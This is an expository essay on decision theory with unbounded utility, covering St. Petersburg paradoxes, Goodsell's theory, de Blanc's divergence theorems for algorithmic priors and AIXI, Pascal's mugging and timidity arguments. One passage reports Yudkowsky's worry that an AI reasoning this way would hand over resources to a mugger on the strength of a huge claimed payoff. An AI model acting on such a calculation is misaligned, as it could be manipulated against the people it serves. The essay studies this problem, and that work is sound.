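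Suppose a gamble has outcomes 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. The numbers only encode preferences, such as preferring an even chance of 3 or 0 to a sure 1. If we replace each outcome with a coin flip between 0 and the next outcome, every replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble should be better. But half of the total probability now goes to 0, half of the original 1/2 goes to 1, half of the original 1/4 goes to 3, and so on, so the new gamble is identical to the original.

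An agent can avoid this contradiction by being indifferent between all infinitely good gambles, so that the replacements make no difference. But she must then consider a half chance of a St. Petersburg ticket, with nothing otherwise, just as good as the ticket itself. Christiano also shows that if she keeps transitivity and a weaker dominance principle, she cannot always rank a mixture of a better and a worse gamble strictly between the two.

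The trouble is worse when outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Take payoffs of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and group them in pairs:

(1, −3), (9, −27), (81, −243), ...

Within each pair, the gain is twice as likely as the loss. The first pair is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3, the second −3, and the third −27. Every part of the gamble is negative. Now leave the first payoff on its own and pair up the rest:

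1, (−3, 9), (−27, 81), ...

In these pairs the loss is twice as likely as the gain, but the gain is three times as large. The first pair is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and the second is worth −18 + 27 = 9. Every part is now worth at least 1.

The contradiction requires only a modest principle: a gamble is at least as good as a given outcome if all of its parts are, and no better than that outcome if none of its parts is better. The gamble is then no better than −1/3 under the first grouping, but at least as good as 1 under the second. Being indifferent between infinitely good gambles does not avoid the contradiction, because every part has a finite value.

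Christiano considers rejecting unbounded utility the easiest way out, but notes that unbounded utility is a claim about what someone wants, which she may not be free to reject. He advises someone committed to it to stop using probabilities to represent her uncertainty and to stop trying to rank gambles at all. He later became somewhat more sympathetic to giving up dominance instead.

### Excluding the gambles, or limiting the principle

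These arguments all mix infinitely many gambles together. A defender can refuse to rank anything without a finite expected utility, as Fishburn's later theory does, but this helps only if nobody faces the excluded gambles. Christiano thinks we do face them, because the expected number of happy people, given his own uncertainty, seems to him to diverge as the expected payoff of the St. Petersburg gamble does. Limiting each gamble to finitely many outcomes is even harder to justify. If a child might later face any of infinitely many decisions, the parents' choice of how to raise the child has infinitely many possible outcomes.

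Martin Smith and Frank Hong exclude the gambles in another way. They hold that whatever an agent knows has probability 1, and that she can know, for example, that a coin will not land heads a hundred times in a row. Goodsell replies with the example of a dart thrown at a board. Unless the dart is certain to hit one of a finite list of points, we can divide the board into infinitely many regions of positive probability. A gamble that pays 1/p units of utility for hitting a region of probability p has infinite expected utility. It is hard to see how knowledge about darts could rule out that gamble.

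Another option is to keep the gambles and restrict the Countable Sure Thing Principle, so that it does not apply to a gamble that is better than all of its outcomes. The motivation is that the unrestricted principle makes an unresolved St. Petersburg ticket better than itself, because an unresolved ticket is better than a resolved one however it turns out. The restriction removes the contradiction in Lin's preferences, but she still pays for a journey that gains her nothing. It also does little to help with the alternating gamble. The principle still applies to that gamble unless the agent ranks it above all of its payoffs, or below all of them if the restriction covers that case too, and there is little reason for either ranking.

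### Goodsell's consistent theory

Goodsell accepts that unbounded utility conflicts with the Countable Sure Thing Principle, but shows that defenders of unbounded utility can keep much else. He proves that a theory can consistently combine complete and transitive preferences, the finite Sure Thing Principle, outcomes of every real utility, and stochastic dominance, the principle that moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones always improves a gamble.

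The proof begins by capping each gamble, so that any utility above t counts as t and any below −t counts as −t. A capped gamble always has a finite expected utility. One gamble is at least as good as another if its capped expectation is at least as high for every sufficiently large t. This rule leaves some gambles unranked, including the alternating one, because its capped expectation switches between positive and negative values as t grows. A further construction extends the ranking to the gambles this rule leaves out.

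Goodsell also shows that a defender can consistently add two symmetry principles: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number preserves the order of two gambles, and flipping their signs reverses it. Together these give the alternating gamble a value of exactly 1/5. The gamble is a coin flip between a sure 1 and the same gamble with every payoff multiplied by −3, so its value v must satisfy v = 1/2 − 3v/2. This value is higher than that of every part in the first grouping and lower than that of every part in the second. A defender therefore has to accept that a gamble's value can lie outside the range of its parts' values.

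The capping rule departs from expected utility even for harmless gambles. Kennaway's example, which pays n units with probability 1/2^n, has an expected utility of 2, but every capped version is worth less than 2, so the rule ranks the gamble below a sure 2. Goodsell shows that his axioms do not settle whether this ranking is a mistake. He doubts that expected utility theory holds for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, since the natural argument for it relies on the principle he has given up.

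He published the theory in the journal *Noûs* as *Decision theory unbound* (2024). With it, he answers the charge that unbounded utility is incoherent, but an agent who follows the theory would still make Lin's journey. In his dissertation, he calls such failures surprising and leaves open whether to give up the Countable Sure Thing Principle or unbounded utility.

Russell gives a further argument against this position in *On two arguments for fanaticism*. Fanaticism is the view that for every good outcome, a tiny chance of some enormous good is even better. Russell proves that it is incompatible with the combination of stochastic dominance and a weak reflection principle, on which X is not better than Y overall if there is some question such that X is not better than Y given any answer to it. In Lin's example, ticket A is not better than B minus $100 whatever A turns out to pay, so the reflection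 principle implies that A is not better overall. But A offers the same prizes as B with the same probabilities, so stochastic dominance implies that A is better than B minus $100. Leaving some gambles unranked does not avoid the conflict, because the reflection principle never requires that Y be better than X.

### The Snickers bar and Methuselah

Bounded utility has problems too, and McGee described one even though he argued for it. If utility is bounded and a Snickers bar today always adds the same amount, then a thousand years of utter happiness would be worth less than the bar if they began late enough. It is hard to believe that rationality requires such indifference to the distant future.

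Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of Methuselah. For any nonzero chance, there is an extension of his life long enough that he prefers that chance of it to a sure dollar. The example requires no assumption about how much a chocolate bar adds. Methuselah's preferences look coherent, but they require unbounded utility unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar.

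Goodsell has a version in which other people's lives are at stake. Suppose that the value of additional happy lives is bounded, and that n lives already come very close to the limit. If a coin lands heads, the world contains one happy person, and if it lands tails, it contains 100n newborn children. We can either give the one person a chocolate bar if the coin lands heads, or save 99n of the children from a painless early death if it lands tails. The other n children survive whichever we choose. If n is large enough, giving the chocolate bar has the higher expected utility.

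Russell and Isaacs find cases like these troubling, especially when they involve saving large numbers of people from harm, and their ranked infinite utilities don't help. They distrust the intuition that tiny chances of vast rewards are not worth much, so they cannot use it to explain away Methuselah. Their reason is that people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. They still think that accepting Lin's losses as a consequence of unbounded utility threatens expected utility theory as a whole, but they consider it reasonable to be suspicious of the Countable Sure Thing Principle, and admit that they are "not sure what to think".

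## Does expected utility exist for an agent that considers every computable hypothesis?

Refusing to rank gambles without a finite expected utility doesn't help an agent whose only options are such gambles. For some agents, every option they have not yet tried is such a gamble. This follows from a theorem in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2007) about agents who give some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits their evidence. A hypothesis is computable if a program with unlimited time and memory could work out its predictions.

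A probability distribution that covers all computable hypotheses is called an algorithmic prior. The best known is Solomonoff's, from 1964, which gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so simpler hypotheses start out more probable.

### The theorem and its proof

In de Blanc's model, the environment is a function that takes a natural number as input and returns another as output. We can think of the input as an action and the output as its result. The agent has tried finitely many inputs, and her utility depends on the output. The theorem has three premises:

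- Every computable function that fits the known results has positive probability.
- These probabilities have a positive computable lower bound. Some computable rule turns the text of any program into a positive number, and if the program expresses one of these hypotheses, the number is no greater than the hypothesis's probability.
- The size of the utility function, ignoring its sign, is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

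The premises imply that the expected utility of every untested input diverges. Solomonoff's prior satisfies the second premise because the rule only has to count bits. Every unbounded computable utility function satisfies the third because it is its own lower bound. A bounded function always has a finite expectation, so for these agents a computable utility function has finite expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

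Suppose that utility equals the output, and that a 200-bit program gives the known results on the tested inputs and 10^100 on every other input. Its weight is 2^−200, or about 6 × 10^−61, so it adds about 6 × 10^39 to the expected utility of any untested input. If twenty more bits are enough to change the output to 10^(10^100), the weight falls by a factor of about a million, but the utility now has more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

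A series diverges if infinitely many of its terms have size 1 or more, because the terms of a convergent series must shrink towards zero. With Solomonoff's weights, payoffs that grow like repeated exponentials are enough to produce such terms. Other priors penalise long programs far more heavily, so the proof needs payoffs that can grow faster than any computable penalty.

1. Number all the programs and choose an untested input k. Let B(n) be the largest output that any program numbered up to n gives on input k, leaving out programs that never halt. De Blanc compares this function to the Busy Beaver numbers, which record how much a machine of a given size can do before it halts.

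2. B exceeds every computable function f infinitely often. If it exceeded f only finitely many times, we could add a constant to f and get a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. But a program can refer to its own number, so some program, numbered m, outputs F(m) on every input. B(m) is then at least F(m), which is a contradiction.

3. Turn each program n into a hypothesis. On tested inputs, it gives the known results. On any other input, it runs program n on k and then searches for an output whose utility is at least as large, in size, as the answer. The third premise guarantees that a program can carry out this search and that the search ends. A utility function that grows very slowly, such as the logarithm of a logarithm, only makes the search longer.

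4. Using the second premise, compute a lower bound on the probability of each hypothesis from step 3. Let q(n) be the largest reciprocal of these bounds for programs numbered up to n, rounded up. This function is computable, so by step 2 B(n) exceeds it for infinitely many n. For each such n, take the hypothesis built from the program that produced B(n). Its utility has a size of at least B(n) and its probability is at least 1/q(n), so its term has a size of at least 1.

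Since B grows without limit, step 4 gives infinitely many different hypotheses, and the sum cannot converge. Some programs in step 3 never halt and so define no hypothesis, but the ones that produce B(n) always halt.

A LessWrong contributor proposed a counterexample using a list of hypotheses in which the ith has probability 3/4^i and never outputs more than 2^i. If utility equals the output, the expected utility of any input is at most 3/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + ... = 3. But the first premise requires positive probability for every computable function that fits the data, and this list leaves most of them out. For example, it omits functions that match one of its members on every tested input but behave completely differently on other inputs. The contributor accepted this correction.

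The exchange also shows that the premise requires the agent to give positive probability even to the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on one particular day next year. She can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving such hypotheses zero probability, but then no evidence could ever convince her that one is true.

### Comparing two options directly

An agent choosing between two untested inputs, k and l, might not need the expected utility of either. She could take the difference between their utilities under each hypothesis and add up the differences, hoping that the enormous terms cancel.

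De Blanc does not discuss this method, but a short extension of his proof shows that it fails too. We change step 3 so that each hypothesis outputs 0 on l and, on k, outputs a number whose utility is larger in absolute value than the utility of 0 by at least the answer of program n. The two utilities then differ by at least that answer, so by step 4 infinitely many terms again have absolute value 1 or more. Swapping k and l produces a second set of hypotheses whose terms have the opposite sign, and we can choose q to cover both sets. The sum of differences therefore has infinitely many terms that are at least 1 and infinitely many that are at most −1. No order of addition gives a finite total, unlike in the Pasadena game, where some orders do.

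### Agents that keep acting

In the 2007 model, an input the agent has already tried is safe because she knows its output. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) uses a model without this safe option. The agent and the environment take turns forever, and each perception may depend on everything she has done so far, so repeating an action can have a new result. A policy specifies her action after every possible history, and her utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of her perceptions.

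The premises about probability stay much the same. The premise about utility is now that a program can sometimes confirm, from a finite part of the sequence, a lower bound on the utility of the whole, and that these bounds can be arbitrarily high. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is always undefined. The environments in the proof do not depend on the agent's actions. They reproduce what she has seen so far and then continue with perceptions of enormous utility.

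De Blanc doubts one assumption, that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares it to caring about your perceptions of your family and friends instead of about them. The theorem does not cover someone who cares about distant people she will never observe, because her utility depends on more than her perceptions. But her expected utility may still not exist. If her hypotheses are programs that also specify how many distant people exist, a short program can specify an enormous number of them. De Blanc suspects that his argument extends to some of these cases.

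De Blanc also suggests an uncomputable utility function, in which the utility of a sequence of perceptions is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Few people value complexity for its own sake, but the example is useful because this utility is unbounded and yet its payoffs cannot outpace the fall in probabilities in the same way, since a short program cannot produce a sequence of high complexity. The expected utility is finite for the prior that he gives as an illustration, in which the nth program on a list has a weight proportional to 2^−n. It is infinite if the weights are 2^−length, because there are so many programs of each length.

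The 2009 theorem concerns agents like AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a theoretical model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as starting with Solomonoff's prior over computable environments and reward functions, then maximizing its expected total reward, either over a fixed time horizon or with later rewards discounted. No other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior. If the individual rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, the total reward is also bounded, so the theorem does not apply to the standard version of AIXI.

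Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, which need not involve rewards. They still require the function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history fixes its utility to within any chosen margin. They also allow only finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step.

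Although Wyeth and Hutter do not say so, these conditions imply that utility is bounded. Suppose it had no upper limit. Since there are finitely many possible first steps, utility would also have no upper limit among the histories that begin with at least one of them. The same would be true of some second step after that, and so on. Together, these steps form an infinite history. However much of it we fix, utility has no upper limit among the histories that share this beginning, which contradicts continuity.

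The condition excludes, for example, an agent whose utility is n if a light first flashes at step n and 0 if it never flashes. De Blanc's theorem covers this agent, since seeing a flash confirms the utility, so her expected utility is infinite whatever she does. Wyeth and Hutter want continuity for a different reason, which is that without it there may be no best policy, even if utility is bounded. For instance, if acting for the first time at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t and never acting gives 0, an agent can always do better by acting one step later.

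### Pascal's mugging

De Blanc had already discussed a related problem with Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others in the summer of 2006. It became known as Pascal's mugging after *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) described a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. Even the far smaller 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion 3s. A short program can compute either number, so Solomonoff's prior does not make the threat nearly improbable enough to offset the number of deaths.

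The stranger might instead kill the people because you paid, but this possibility offsets the original threat only if the two probabilities are almost exactly equal. Any difference between them that is not unimaginably small outweighs everything else when multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky trusted his refusal to pay more than the calculation, but could not say what was wrong with it. He worried that an AI built to reason this way would follow the calculation.

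Bostrom's (2009) version, the dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, uses smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for his wallet. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, or 1 unit of utility. Pascal gives the promise a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, so its expected utility is 100 units and the exchange has an expected gain of 99. When Pascal says he has doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that the offer is finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

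A mugging needs only one large finite payoff. Pascal could believe in just two possible outcomes and still hand over his wallet, because his expected utilities exist and paying has the higher one. De Blanc's theorem concerns the sum over all hypotheses, including those that no mugger has mentioned. If that sum diverges, the agent has no expected utilities to justify either paying or refusing. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, considers this problem worse than losing five dollars and regrets not making that clear in his original post.

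He also thinks Bostrom's figures are too small to show the difficulty, because he would give a random stranger's claim to such powers a probability below 1 in 10^18. Even an offer to save 10^100 lives might not be worth accepting if the full story behind it takes more than 332 bits to specify, since 2^−332 is about 10^−100. But this reply fails for 10^(10^100) lives, because the story would need to be more than 10^100 bits long.

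### Bounds, penalties and finite beliefs

Any bound on utility rules out divergent sums, but it prevents a mugging only if the bound multiplied by the probability of the payoff is less than the utility of the money demanded. With Bostrom's figures, Pascal keeps his wallet if no number of extra days can be worth more than 10^16 units, which on Bostrom's original scale is the value of about 27 trillion happy years. If the limit is 10^18 units, the mugger can still offer enough to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet.

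Another remedy is to assign lower probabilities to higher stakes. Peter Baumann suggests that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promised reward grows. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post from 2010, objects that the mugger would use the same magic to provide any reward, so what matters is the probability that the magic exists. A larger promise can still be less credible, though. But Pascal is protected from every offer only if his trust falls at least as fast as the reward rises, and Baumann needs a reason for it to fall that fast.

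The economist Robin Hanson argues that if the fate of X people depends on a single choice, only a few people can be in a position to make it, so the prior probability of being in that position should be roughly 1/X. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. If we multiply a hypothesis's weight of 2^−length by 1/X, and each life adds one unit of utility, its term in the expected utility is only about 2^−length, and terms of that size can have a finite sum. This reasoning applies less clearly to Bostrom's mugger, who offers Pascal extra days of life but no power over anyone else.

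If the penalty makes every expected utility finite while the other premises hold, it must violate de Blanc's second premise. Under the penalty, we couldn't calculate a lower bound on a hypothesis's probability without knowing how much is at stake, which would mean running a program that may never halt. A LessWrong commenter thinks this premise makes the theorem easy to oversell, since it requires a number for every program, including those that express no hypothesis. A defender of unbounded utility can reasonably reject the premise, but she must then also reject Solomonoff's prior and any other prior whose weights we can calculate from the program's text.

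Penalising whole hypotheses is also not enough if they can involve chance. If a program uses random bits to run the St. Petersburg gamble, its contribution to expected utility is infinite at any positive weight. To avoid this, the agent would have to reduce the probability of each large prize within the gamble or give the whole hypothesis a probability of zero.

Yudkowsky raises a different problem about evidence. Suppose the mugger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives and then tears open the sky to prove his powers. An agent whose prior probability of being able to affect so many people was one in 10^(10^100) should still refuse to pay. She would need more than 10^100 bits of evidence, and whatever she saw, it would be more probable that her neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to fake it. She would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fitted every observation if it implied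 that humanity's descendants could be that numerous.

The penalty does not cause this problem at the scale of the known universe. If humans now control the fate of 10^80 future centuries of life, Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being in their position at around 10^−68, and about 226 bits of evidence can overcome a prior that low. He finds the consequences for larger numbers unsatisfactory, but he sees no better candidate than a prior that penalises both complexity and leverage.

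An agent could instead keep every expected utility finite by restricting her beliefs to finitely many outcomes. This restriction has some support from physics, because if a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, our reachable future has finitely many possible histories. But she would have to be certain of that physics. The restriction also doesn't solve Pascal's mugging, since a finite list of outcomes can include the mugger's offer.

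She can get finite expectations without going that far. A commenter in the dispute over Savage's axioms observed that it is enough for probabilities to fall faster than utilities grow. But by de Blanc's theorem, she must then give up at least one of the two premises about her probabilities or have a utility function that fails the third premise.

### The price of refusing

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that refusing to chase tiny chances also has unwelcome consequences. In their opening example, you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades,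 you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working.

Beckstead and Thomas call you timid if you turn down some trade of this kind however large the reward, and reckless if you are a fanatic, willing to give up any sure reward for a tiny chance of a large enough one. The only other possibility is to deny that preferences are transitive. An expected utility maximizer is timid if its utility is bounded above and reckless if it is not. On weak further assumptions, a reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward for certain.

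Timidity makes choices depend on things they cannot affect. If utility is bounded and enough good lives exist in distant galaxies, the world's utility is already close to the bound, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty adds almost none. It is hard to believe that the importance of helping them depends on what happened long ago in another galaxy.

Ignoring small probabilities doesn't work well either. If every exact outcome of a gamble is improbable, the agent would have to ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, in which she ignores only the most extreme results, except to break ties. But if her probability threshold is 0.00001 and value is unbounded, she will still give up any sure reward for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one, which is hardly less reckless than having no threshold.

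Even when utility is bounded, improbable hypotheses can decide what an agent does. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records show a long and happy past, although its historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide centuries of misery. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are false. If the records are true, the world is already near the upper limit of utility, so further benefits add little. An agent with bounded utility may therefore choose the second policy, even though she is almost certain that it will help no one.
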